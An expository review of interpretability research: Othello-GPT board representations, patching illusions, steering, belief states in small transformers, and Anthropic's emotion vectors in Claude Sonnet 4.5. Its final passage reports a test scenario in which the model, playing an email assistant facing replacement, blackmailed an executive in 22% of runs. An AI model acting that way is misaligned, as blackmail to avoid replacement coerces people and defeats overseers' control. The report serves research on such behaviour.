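Othello-GPT's board representation explains only part of what the network does. From about move 30 onwards, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a cruder check may be enough. Editing the board in late positions still had the predicted effect, with 0.112 errors instead of 1.988. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one circuit for the task. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports that even a transformer with one layer and one attention head encodes the board linearly, but that these networks use the information only in certain layers and at certain game lengths.

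In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues tried to predict each unit's activation from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. For 913 of the 2,048 units in layer 5, the questions accounted for more than 70% of the variance. They also describe a unit that Lin and colleagues found in 2024. If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, this unit marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. Its activation doesn't depend on who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so the unit alone would sometimes be wrong.

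To test whether such units work as described, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns of three squares for each playable square, either of which makes a move there legal. They set the units for one pattern to zero, then compared positions that contained only that pattern (targets) with positions that contained only the other (controls). For the 48 squares outside the central sixteen, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of target positions and 7.9% of control positions. This difference is good evidence that the units detect their particular pattern. But the drop was smaller in roughly two thirds of target positions, so other parts of the network must support the same moves.

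Lin and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics". This is compatible with the claim that it represents the board, because their A4 unit updates the board representation and many of the later units respond to patterns on the board. Li and colleagues' 2025 paper on world models gives Othello-GPT as an example of this combination. The local rules do cast doubt on how far the network's competence extends. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the total probability the network assigns to illegal moves rises as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% near the end. The paper also recounts that a network trained on championship games treated the same board differently depending on how the game had reached it. Most of that network's games became invalid when experimenters replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones.

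Cao and colleagues tested whether the activations of the random-game version reveal broken rules. They inserted three kinds of illegal move: on an occupied square, on an empty square where the disc trapped nothing, and out of turn. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish the three kinds. A label-free measure, based on how far the activations shift from one move to the next, ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time.

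These results show that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, and the researchers leave the causal test to future work. Some of the information is easy to find in the input. A program could detect a move on an occupied square by looking for a repeated token, since a playable square becomes occupied only when its token appears in the list. Moves that trap no pieces are a better test, because recognising them requires knowing the colours of the pieces on the board.

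### Patches through an idle pathway

A patch can produce exactly the predicted output and still mislead. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues argued that it may act through a pathway that is inactive when the network runs normally. A small program makes the problem concrete. It stores three numbers. The first is the posterior for a good mood, but nothing reads it. The second is always zero. The third is another copy of the posterior. To make its forecast, the program takes as its posterior

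third number + 2 × second number

In normal use the second number adds nothing, and the forecast depends only on the third.

Suppose a base review has a posterior of 0.2 and a source review has 0.8. The program stores (0.2, 0, 0.2) for the base and (0.8, 0, 0.8) for the source. The experimenter patches along the direction that gives the first two numbers equal weight. The source differs from the base by (0.6, 0) in those numbers, and the component of this difference along the chosen direction is (0.3, 0.3). Adding it to the base gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The program then forecasts from the third number plus twice the second, which is 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.8. Replacing the posterior would give the same forecast, but the patch did not change the third number, which is the one the program normally uses.

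Wu and colleagues replied that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the real cases reported by Makelov and colleagues to how that group had trained and evaluated its patches. In the small program, patching each number separately shows which one affects the forecast. Replacing the first or second number with the source's value does nothing, while replacing the third moves the forecast all the way. A real network spreads a feature over many directions, including some that have no effect on later layers, so a useful patch may well contain an idle component.

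The edits to the Othello board could in principle also have worked through a pathway that the network does not normally use. The best evidence against this is that, in the unedited network, the first layer's attention heads write along the same direction that the edits use for "empty". Ablating pattern-detecting units provides further evidence, because it weakens the network's ordinary predictions without inserting a new board.

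### When the map does the inference

Causal abstraction raises the same worry as an overly complicated probe, because the map may do the inference itself. In the earlier example of reviewers who repeat or switch sentiment, the model could be a lookup table with a row for each string of clue words. The table has no separate entry for the posterior or the last word, but each row corresponds to a value of both. A map could convert a row into those two values, swap the posterior for another, and convert the new pair back into a row.

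Suppose the base is "lovely, flimsy" and the source supplies a posterior of 0.8. The map must then select a row with a posterior of 0.8 and a negative last word. "Flimsy, flimsy" is such a row, and its forecast is 0.32. The table passes the same patching test as the program that calculates a posterior, because the map has done the inference.

In 2025 Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, almost any network can match any algorithm if the map may take any form. They obtained perfect matches even from language models with random weights, which could not do the task. A successful patch is therefore evidence about the network only if the map is too simple to perform the computation itself.

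Most researchers use only linear maps, and so assume that networks encode features linearly. This can mislead them, as it did with Othello-GPT, where the first linear probes failed only because they had the wrong labels. Nanda and colleagues imagine a unit that stores the square of the distance between two bodies. The unit is a non-linear code for distance but a linear code for squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation. So whether a map counts as simple depends partly on how the experimenter describes the variable.

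It also helps to fit the map on some inputs and test it on others, though a map that has learned the whole algorithm would pass that test too. The scrambled version of Othello meets both standards, because Chawla and colleagues fitted their rotation on one set of games and tested it on another, and a rotation cannot compute which discs change colour.

### Strength, direction and context

Steering can also push activations to values they would never take in normal use. If the original calculator stores 0.8 and an experimenter adds 0.5, the posterior becomes 1.3 and the forecast becomes 0.98, above its normal limit of 0.8. The forecast moves in the right direction but corresponds to no mood. In a language model, strong steering often ruins the generated text.

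A failed intervention under such conditions is weak evidence of what the network normally does, and even a successful one needs careful interpretation. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that adding vectors at all eight layers may be more than their edits require. The network's correct legal moves for the impossible Othello boards are reassuring, because damage from unusual activations would be unlikely to produce them.

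Whether a vector works also depends on the text to which the experimenter applies it. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measure the effect of steering by the total probability of the words that express a concept. For a small intervention, they show that

change in probability ≈ σₚ(Jv) × σₚ(r) × Corrₚ(r, Jv)

Here p is the model's probability distribution over the next token, and v is the added vector. J describes how each token's score responds to small changes in the activations, so Jv lists the changes in score that v produces. The list r contains 1 for each token that expresses the concept and 0 for the others. σₚ is a standard deviation and Corrₚ is a correlation, both weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

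Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity is high if the vector has a large effect of any kind on the output. Responsiveness equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the total probability that the concept's words already have, so it is largest when q is 0.5. Alignment is positive if the vector raises the scores of the concept's words relative to those of other words, and negative if it lowers them.

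Suppose the concept's words have a total probability of 0.1, and the vector raises their scores by 0.5 and leaves all other scores unchanged. Capacity is then 0.15, responsiveness 0.3 and alignment 1, so the probability rises by about 0.045. If the words had started at a probability of 0.0001, the same increase in scores would have added only about 0.00005. An experimenter might easily conclude from the second case that the vector is unrelated to the concept.

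Shafran and Geva tested this account on 50 concepts in four language models. Steering had an 84% smaller effect where capacity was low and a 95% smaller effect where responsiveness was low. Where alignment was low, a vector could suppress the concept it was supposed to promote. The best direction for a concept also changed from one context to another. A direction that was best in one context achieved at most about 40% of the alignment of the best direction in a new context. A vector's average effect over many texts is therefore a poor guide to its effect on any one of them.

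As long as the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the most probable 2.5%. Steering in this range mostly shifts probability among continuations that the context already supports. The Othello edits were more drastic because they made moves probable that were illegal on the original board and so had almost no probability before the edit.

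The same experiments help explain why a probe that detects a feature accurately may steer the model poorly. Only a few dozen directions, about 1% of the dimensions of the activations, had much influence on the output in a given context, and a probe can be accurate while using other directions. When Shafran and Geva restricted their probes to influential directions, median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model.

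## Small models trained on data with a known hidden cause

Nobody can calculate the true posterior for a latent feature of ordinary text, so researchers can't check a language model's forecasts or activations against it. Some therefore train a small network on sequences from a process they designed themselves, which lets them calculate the exact posterior at every step. Their experiments bear on the premise that Sutskever's argument left open, that inferring the hidden cause is the only practical way to predict well.

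### What the theory guarantees

Training adjusts a language model to reduce its average surprise at the next token. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) sets out a standard result: with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the posterior predictive distribution gives the lowest average surprise. This is the same weighted sum that gave the best forecasts for the invented reviews. It is optimal because, for any context, average surprise is lowest when the forecast equals the true probabilities, which the weighted sum gives. The result holds for every architecture, so it identifies the best output but not how a network would produce it.

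Xie and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the prompt is a list of examples and so does not resemble the documents the model learned from. In their framework, each training document comes from a hidden Markov model, which has a hidden state that changes at random from step to step and determines how probable each symbol is. A latent "concept" sets the probabilities of moving between states. In short biographies, for example, a name usually leads to a nationality and then to an occupation. A prompt that lists names with nationalities goes from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", a transition that would rarely occur in a biography. The ideal predictor has to identify the concept despite these unnatural transitions.

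The proof compares each rival concept θ with the concept behind the prompt, θ*. After n examples, the odds of θ against θ* are the prior odds multiplied by

exp(n · r(θ))

where r(θ) is the average, per example, of the logarithm of how probable the prompt is under θ divided by how probable it is under θ*. If r(θ) settles at a negative value, the rival's share of the posterior shrinks towards zero.

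Suppose each example is twice as probable under θ* as under another concept. Ten examples then multiply the odds of θ* by about 1,000. If the joins reduced the factor to 4/3, ten examples would still multiply the odds by about 18. If they reduced it below one, the predictor could settle on the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues exclude this case with a condition they call distinguishability, which requires the evidence within an example to outweigh the largest error the joins can cause. Under this condition, the predictor's most probable answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows.

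The proof assumes that the model fits the training distribution perfectly, that the prompt's concept belongs to the family used in training, and that the separator between examples does not strongly favour one concept. It also assumes that, in the right concept, every hidden state can be reached from every other in one step. Real networks and real text satisfy these assumptions only roughly, if at all. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, a philosophical paper on Hume and causal learning, therefore notes that the result is not a theorem about arbitrary natural-language prompts.

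Wu also describes a variant of the lookup table with a calculator attached. The system calculates and outputs the correct posterior for a hidden bit but does not use it in a task that depends on the bit, so it gets half the cases wrong.

A network could also make good forecasts without an internal state that represents the concept. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) starts from the same mixture of hidden Markov models but explains learning from a prompt as kernel regression, which averages the answers of the earlier examples and gives more weight to those that resemble the new case. The theory of ideal prediction therefore does not determine which mechanism a network uses.

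### Bayesian wind tunnels

Agarwal and colleagues tested how closely real networks approach the ideal forecast on controlled tasks they call Bayesian wind tunnels. In one task, every sequence comes from a new random pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. The network is shown some of the pairs and must predict the output for a new input, with all the unused outputs equally likely. The network trained on 100,000 of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, so it could not have memorised the ones in the test. In another task, every sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five hidden states, and a header encodes that model's probabilities.

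Transformers with about 2.7 million parameters came very close to the exact answer. On a scale from 0 (identical forecasts) to 1 (nothing in common), the average difference was 0.027 for new inputs in the pairing task and 0.018 in the hidden Markov task. Simple feed-forward networks of similar size were worse by orders of magnitude.

In a third task, the network had to recall which of 16 targets had accompanied a given cue. A transformer was right every time. An LSTM, an older design that compresses all its earlier input into a fixed-size state, was right 0.5% of the time, about chance. Good training incentives are evidently not enough if the architecture makes the calculation difficult.

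A model cannot solve these tasks by recalling whole sequences, but it could still use other shortcuts. In the pairing task, a program can produce the exact forecast by spreading probability evenly over the outputs it has not yet seen. We could describe this as eliminating hypotheses about the pairing or as keeping a list of used outputs, much as we could describe a tally of a reviewer's clue words in two ways.

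The hidden Markov task is harder to reduce to a list, though the header supplies the rules, so the network only has to infer the current state. The paper is also inconsistent about what the network is trained to predict, giving the next symbol in one passage and the posterior over hidden states in another. If the network was trained to predict the posterior, the result shows that a transformer can calculate it, but not that training on symbol prediction would lead it to do so.

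### Belief states

Researchers call the posterior over the hidden states of such a process, given the symbols so far, a belief state. After each new symbol x, an ideal observer updates it by the rule

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

Here η is the old list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. Entry (i, j) of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. Multiplying η by T⁽ˣ⁾ gives a weight for each new state, and the denominator is the sum of these weights, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

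*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the rule with a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who starts at an unknown point gives each of the three stages a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is a 1, either the process was at the stage that always emits a 1 (probability 1/3) or it was at the random stage and the bit was 1 (probability 1/6). The first explanation is twice as probable, so the chance that a random bit comes next is 2/3.

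| Symbols seen | 0 due | 1 due | Random bit due | Next symbol is 0 | Symbol after next is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Three of these belief states give the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts for the one after it. An observer who kept only the forecast for the next symbol could not correctly predict the symbols after it. Predicting all future symbols therefore requires the belief state, or enough information to calculate it.

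This argument applies most directly to a predictor that discards each symbol after reading it. A transformer can still access every earlier symbol in its context, so it could in principle compute each forecast from scratch. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether its activations contain belief states.

### A fractal in the activations

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols. A belief state is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state. The belief states for all possible inputs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers fitted a linear regression from the 64 activations at the last layer to the three probabilities, and its predictions reproduced the fractal.

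The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when the regression was fitted to 20% of the inputs and tested on the rest. When the belief states were shuffled among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

The controls show that the pattern is not an artifact of the regression. But for Mess3, the belief state can be computed from the next-symbol forecast with a simple linear formula, so any network that predicts well must have something equivalent to the belief state at its last layer. This world model would not count as emergent by Li and colleagues' definition.

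A second experiment avoids the problem. Its process emits two random bits and then a third that indicates whether the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol forecast. The regression did not recover the predicted pattern from the last layer's activations, but did from the activations of all layers together. Distances between the decoded belief states closely matched distances between the true ones (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-symbol forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had kept distinctions that were unnecessary for forecasting the next symbol, and apparently discarded them before the output.

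### How attention constrains the update

The update rule works through the symbols in order, whereas a transformer layer processes all positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how one-layer transformers deal with this mismatch. They found a fractal in the activations immediately after attention, but a different one from the pattern of true belief states. It closely follows this formula for the estimate at position d:

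P(S_d) + Σ_s [P(S_d | z_s) − P(S_d)]

S_d is the hidden state at position d, and z_s is the symbol at position s. The estimate is the average probability of each hidden state plus a correction for every symbol so far. Each correction is calculated as though the other symbols were unknown.

In one of their processes, there are three hidden states. The current state changes to each of the other two with probability 0.15 per step, and each state has a preferred symbol that it emits 60% of the time. Seeing that symbol once raises the state's probability from 0.33 to 0.60, a correction of 0.27. The correction shrinks by a factor of 0.55 for every step further back, and the attention weights in the trained networks fell at about this rate. If the same symbol appears twice in a row, adding both corrections to 0.33 gives 0.75, close to the exact posterior of 0.73. But in a long run of the symbol,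 the sum approaches 0.93 while the exact posterior approaches 0.82. The sum is too high because it doesn't reduce a repetition's correction when the state is already probable.

The second half of the layer acts on each position separately and transforms this pattern into one that closely matches the true belief states. A weighted sum of the input symbols could produce the first pattern but not the second, which helps show what the network has contributed.

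The theory also correctly predicted when a single attention head would fail. If the hidden state changes often enough, a symbol's correction should be positive at one distance and negative at the next. A single head cannot produce this alternation because attention weights cannot be negative. Networks with one head predicted worse and had an incomplete pattern of belief states. In networks with two heads, one supplied the positive corrections and the other the negative ones. A correct prediction like this is harder to dismiss than a resemblance between two pictures. Still, Piotrowski and colleagues have no formula for the final bending, and their account of the first pattern becomes less accurate when the symbols are very informative about the state.

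### A common cause with one case withheld

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, observe that earlier studies of belief states mostly analysed cases that had appeared in the networks' training data. They designed a task in which some cases could be withheld from training. The task has three contexts, each with a cause and two effects. All three variables are either plus or minus. The cause is equally likely to be either, and each effect independently matches it with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context.

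Each context has six symbols of its own, one for each value of each variable. To generate data, a program picks a context, samples the three values and writes their symbols in random order, followed by a separator. A symbol's position therefore does not reveal whether it is the cause or an effect. When the cause comes last, the network has to predict it from the two effects.

The evidence about the cause is easiest to express in log-odds. Each effect adds or subtracts

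λ = ln(p / (1 − p))

Two effects give 2λ or −2λ if they agree and 0 if they disagree. For p = 0.8, the probability that the cause is plus is 0.8 after one plus effect and 16/17 after two, the same as for the reviewer's mood.

Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 two-layer transformers, each with one attention head per layer and 4,051 parameters in total. They used 15 random seeds for each choice of which context to partly withhold. In that context, whenever the cause came after both effects, they removed it from the training objective and hid it from attention. The networks could learn everything else about the context, but were never trained to infer its cause from two effects.

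The groups of three are independent, so a lookup table with only 91 rows would give every forecast the task requires, and a network of this size could plausibly store one. Withholding these cases is essential because a table built from the training data would have no rows for them. The network could handle them only by applying what it had learned in the other contexts.

The networks did this reasonably well. Their error on the withheld cases was about ten times their overall error, but far below that of a random baseline. They were particularly good at predicting that the missing symbol would be the cause. Their log-odds for its value matched λ after one effect, but fell short of 2λ after two effects that agreed. However, Mohammadpour and Franke kept the version of each network whose predictions were closest to the exact Bayesian ones on validation data, which somewhat favours a Bayesian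 result.

The networks also learned which variables depend on which. When they were given the cause, changing one effect altered their forecast of the other by no more than their usual error. Changing the cause altered that forecast by 0.56 on average, compared with the correct figure of 0.60.

### Where the network keeps the evidence

Only one attention layer in each network was useful, and it roughly averaged the activations for the two symbols. Mohammadpour and Franke found a direction in the averaged activations that they call a belief coordinate. It is positive when the effects seen so far favour plus, negative when they favour minus and zero when they disagree. A second effect that agrees with the first does not move the coordinate further from zero, because averaging two equal values leaves the value unchanged. The coordinate therefore takes only three values, while the correct log-odds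 take five.

The missing information about quantity comes from the final normalisation step, which rescales the activations to a standard size. The activations contain both the belief coordinate and a part that identifies which variables have appeared. The identity vectors for the three variables sum to zero, so the average of any two vectors has the opposite direction to the third and is about half as long.

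In an example with invented numbers, the belief part has length 1 and the identity part has length 3 after one effect, so the total length is √(1 + 9), or 3.16. After two agreeing effects, the belief part still has length 1 but the identity part shrinks to 1.5, so the total is √(1 + 2.25), or 1.80. Rescaling both totals to the same size makes the belief part 1.75 times as large in the second case as in the first. In the withheld cases, the real activations shrank only 67% as much as in the other contexts, so rescaling amplified the belief too little and the log-odds fell short of 2λ.

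The researchers then added various amounts of the belief coordinate to the activations. If the coordinate represents evidence about the cause, changing it should alter the forecasts for both the cause and the unseen effect, and Bayes' rule fixes the relation between them:

2·P(effect is plus) − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2·P(cause is plus) − 1)

When p = 0.8, an edit that raises the probability of a plus to 0.8 for the cause should raise it to 0.68 for the effect. The networks followed this relation closely across the range of edits, and most closely when p was 0.9. When the networks had already seen two effects, the same edit changed the cause's log-odds more, as expected from the normalisation step.

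Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because an edit that turns the state for a plus into the state for a minus should produce forecasts the network has already learned. Agreement at values that no ordinary input produces is more informative, because the two forecasts could easily have differed there. As with the edits to the Othello board, raising the scores of certain symbols would not be enough to pass this test.

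Mohammadpour and Franke call the mechanism genuine Bayesian inference for this task. That fairly describes how the parts work together, though no single state holds the posterior until the last step, and the result is only approximate on cases the network was not trained on. Unlike a reviewer's mood, the cause also appears as a symbol in every group of three, so the networks had many chances to learn its values directly. They could not have learned that it is a cause, because the data would look exactly the same if the first effect caused it and it caused the second.

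### Models built to infer the latent variable

If inferring the hidden cause helps a network predict, then making the network infer it should improve predictions in unfamiliar cases. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* with two kinds of network. Both receive a set of example inputs and outputs, then predict the output for a new input. The first is an ordinary transformer, in which the new input can attend to the examples directly. The second has a bottleneck. One part of the network compresses the examples into a short list of numbers, and another part predicts the output using only that list and the new input.

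Suppose the examples are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and the new input is 9. A predictor that has inferred a slope of 2 predicts 18, while one that averages the earlier outputs, weighted by similarity, cannot predict more than 6. Mittal and colleagues expected ordinary transformers to rely on such similarity comparisons and the bottleneck to prevent this.

Their tasks included regression, classification, puzzles from intelligence tests and a real dataset in which the latent variable is the set of genes that experimenters had switched off. Both kinds of network did well in familiar conditions, and the ordinary ones were usually slightly better. The researchers then tested regression and classification on inputs with three times the usual spread, and the other tasks on unseen combinations of familiar latent components. All the networks became much worse at regression, though the ordinary ones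 declined slightly less. Both kinds generalised fairly well on the remaining tasks. The bottleneck gave no significant advantage on any task.

In most tasks, a linear probe could read the true latent variable from the bottleneck accurately, and much better than from the raw examples. Training the network explicitly to encode the latent variable hardly improved its predictions. But when the researchers replaced the second part of the network with the correct formula, the modified network solved most of the tasks, even in unfamiliar conditions. In the example above, the original network had encoded the slope of 2 but had not learned to multiply by it outside the familiar range. The main exception was a regression task whose latent variable was a set of neural-network weights, which the examples did not determine well enough.

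Mittal and colleagues also looked for activations they could patch to make the network predict as if the latent variable had a different value. They found them in the bottleneck model but not in the ordinary transformers. They add that editing a layer until a linear decoder outputs a different latent value generally does not change an ordinary transformer's predictions to match.

### Why the results differ

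The formula for ideal prediction has two factors, which *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) labels "infer latent" and "condition on the latent". A network can learn one well and the other badly. Mittal and colleagues' bottleneck models mostly failed at the second, as does the system in Wu's example that calculates a posterior but does not use it. Mohammadpour and Franke's networks had a milder form of this problem. In the withheld cases, the belief coordinate was almost the same as in the other contexts, and the error arose when later steps turned it into a forecast.

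The two studies also tested different kinds of generalisation. The withheld common-cause cases recombined familiar symbols and required an operation that the networks had been trained on in other contexts. Mittal and colleagues' networks also handled new combinations fairly well. They failed worst in regression on inputs far outside the training range, which the common-cause experiment did not test. The two studies' findings about outputs therefore do not conflict.

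The failed search in ordinary transformers is harder to reconcile with the belief coordinate, possibly because Mittal and colleagues let every token attend to every other, including the new input. Their networks therefore did not need a summary of the examples that would serve for any question. Mohammadpour and Franke's networks processed each symbol before the next one arrived, and the same state had to support forecasts of both the cause and the other effect. Language models are more like Mohammadpour and Franke's networks in this respect.

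That explanation is a conjecture, because the studies also differ in network size and in the complexity of their latent variables. Mittal and colleagues point out that an ordinary transformer may spread a latent variable over many layers and positions, so a search could easily miss it. Their negative result is therefore weaker evidence than their finding about the bottleneck, because there they knew where to look.

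### From small models to large ones

These experiments show that training on prediction can produce more than records of which symbols occur together. The common-cause networks, with only 4,051 parameters, transferred an inference to cases they had not been trained on. The experiments do not show that accurate prediction requires such an inference, since some of the tasks have shortcuts that give the same forecasts.

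Large language models learn under very different conditions from these small networks. Text has many latent features at once, and no known process generates it. Training can also bring a small network close to the best possible predictions on one simple task, but no language model comes that close on text in general. Xie and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on synthetic documents from a mixture of hidden Markov models. Larger networks were better at learning from examples in a prompt, even when they had the same average loss on the training distribution as smaller ones. Networks that predict equally well overall can evidently differ in how they use their context, so a mechanism found in a small network may be absent from a large one, or vice versa.

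The small models are a better guide to what researchers should look for. A probe of the belief coordinate in the common-cause networks would detect which value of the cause the evidence favours, but not how strongly, because the strength depends on the normalisation step. If a similar probe of a language model found only the direction of the evidence, researchers should not conclude that the strength of the evidence does not affect the model's forecasts.

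## Emotion concepts and other inferred features in large language models

The obvious explanation for a chatbot writing that it is sorry or delighted is that it has learned to imitate people who write such things. Emotional wording is therefore a standard example of output that might reflect only knowledge of which words go together. Anthropic tested this explanation on its own September 2025 chatbot model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for internal states that correspond to emotions, then changed them to see how the model's behaviour changed.

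The way language models are trained gives a reason to expect them to represent emotion concepts. During pretraining, a model learns to predict mostly human writing. A frustrated customer continues a message differently from a satisfied one, so representing the writer's emotion can help the model predict the text. This is Sutskever's argument applied to a single feature. During post-training, developers teach the model to write the replies of one character, an AI assistant. If the model uses the same machinery to write this character as it uses to predict people, emotion concepts could affect what the assistant does as well as how it sounds.

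### How to make an emotion vector

Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 emotion words, including "happy", "brooding" and "desperate". For each word, they had Sonnet 4.5 write twelve short stories on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in all. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through what happened. In one of the "desperate" stories, a man whose rent cheque has bounced takes his games console to a pawn shop.

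The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. If a_e is the average over all the stories for emotion e, the raw vector is

v_e = a_e − (1/171) Σ_j a_j

Subtracting the average for all 171 emotions removes what the stories have in common, such as being short fiction. Since every emotion appears with the same 100 topics, differences between topics should mostly cancel out too.

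The raw vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. To clean them, the researchers recorded activations on dialogues with no emotional content and found the directions in which these varied most, keeping enough directions to account for half the variance. They then removed those directions from each emotion vector:

v_e′ = v_e − Σ_k (v_e · p_k) p_k

Each p_k is one of the neutral directions, with length 1 and at right angles to the others. In two dimensions, if neutral text varies along the first axis, an emotion vector of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Removing these directions made the readings less noisy but did not change the main findings. The researchers think some confounds from the stories probably remain.

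Each vector can be used as a probe, which measures how strongly a token's activations point in its direction, or as a steering vector. Most results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.

### Changing only the dose

On new documents, the vectors responded most strongly to passages that fit their emotions. Vectors that only detected emotional words might do the same, so the researchers also wrote messages in which only a number changed. In one, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol for back pain. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that as the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector responded more strongly and the "calm" vector less. The researchers measured these responses just before the model began its reply.

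In a second version, a cheerful user says that either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg of Tylenol has taken all the pain away and asks for help getting more. Early layers showed no systematic difference between the two messages. In later layers, the "terrified" vector responded much more to the larger dose, especially just before the reply. The user sounds equally happy in both messages, so the user's tone alone does not explain the difference.

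This is better evidence than the probes for a chatbot user's age or education, whose accuracy a text classifier could match. A classifier that had learned emotional words from the stories would probably not distinguish a dose of 1,000 from one of 8,000. The model has to combine the number with information about the drug, though it may have learned this from the many frightened texts about overdoses.

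Two other tests make word-counting an unlikely explanation. In one, a user said that a marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good", then described an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. In the later layers, the activation of the "happy" vector differed between the versions throughout the identical part. In the other, users said they were or were not feeling a certain emotion. Early layers responded to the emotion word in both cases, but by the late layers the response to the negated version had fallen almost to zero.

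### Whose emotion, and for how long

The emotion vectors track whichever emotion is most relevant to the text at that point, no matter whose it is, while the calculator tracks only one reviewer's mood.

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages whose emotional tone differed from that of a suitable reply. Readings at the end of the user's message barely correlated with readings just before the reply (r = 0.11). The readings just before the reply predicted the emotional tone of its first 20 tokens better (r = 0.87) than those at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59).

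The model also seems to represent the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. The researchers made new vectors from dialogues in which the two speakers had different emotions. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were almost perpendicular to those for the other speaker's, and it made little difference which speaker was the assistant. The results were similar when the speakers were just "Person 1" and "Person 2".

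The researchers then looked for a lasting emotional state. They generated dialogues in which a preamble gave a character's emotion, but the character might hide it, discuss a neutral topic or talk about somebody else. A probe trained to identify the emotion from 15 options was 39% to 83% accurate on held-out dialogues, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated the probe most had little discernible emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that the probe may have learned quirks of the generated dialogues. Testing on held-out dialogues could not rule this out, because they came from the same source as the training dialogues.

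The failed probe does not show that the model loses track of a character's emotion, because the model could infer the emotion again from earlier tokens when needed. A chatbot that sounds gloomy throughout a conversation may therefore be inferring gloom repeatedly from the same text.

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person feeling an emotion and that depend on these internal representations. They explicitly do not claim that the model feels anything. Since the same vectors apply to the user, the assistant and characters in stories, a strong "sad" reading could mean that the model is processing a sad story.

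### What the model says it prefers

To see whether the vectors affect choices, the researchers listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose between every pair, presenting each pair in both orders. They turned its choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players by their results against each other. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

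They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the vectors on the words describing it. The "blissful" reading correlated with an activity's rating at 0.71, and the "hostile" reading at −0.74. Such correlations could arise simply because the pleasantness of a description affects both the reading and the rating.

The researchers therefore added an emotion vector to the activations for half of the activities while the model read the choices. The "blissful" vector raised the Elo ratings of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that would otherwise win half its comparisons with an equally rated rival would win about 77% with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

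The researchers repeated this with 35 vectors in all. The more strongly an emotion had correlated with preference before steering, the more steering with its vector changed preference (r = 0.85). This links the effect of adding a vector to what happens when nobody intervenes, which most steering experiments don't do. But many of the 35 vectors differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is, so they are not independent tests, and that one difference could produce much of the agreement.

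The intervention was also large. Each added vector was half as long as a typical activation at that layer, and it was added over the description of the activity. Adding a hostility vector to the activations for "format data into tables" may change how the model interprets the activity, as well as its preference for it.

### Blackmail and cheating

The experiments on harmful behaviour used smaller vectors, at most a tenth of the typical length of the activations. In one scenario, the model plays an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company. The company's emails reveal that another AI system will soon replace Alex, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. (Anthropic's summary gives 22% as the rate across a set of similar scenarios, but the paper gives it for this one.)

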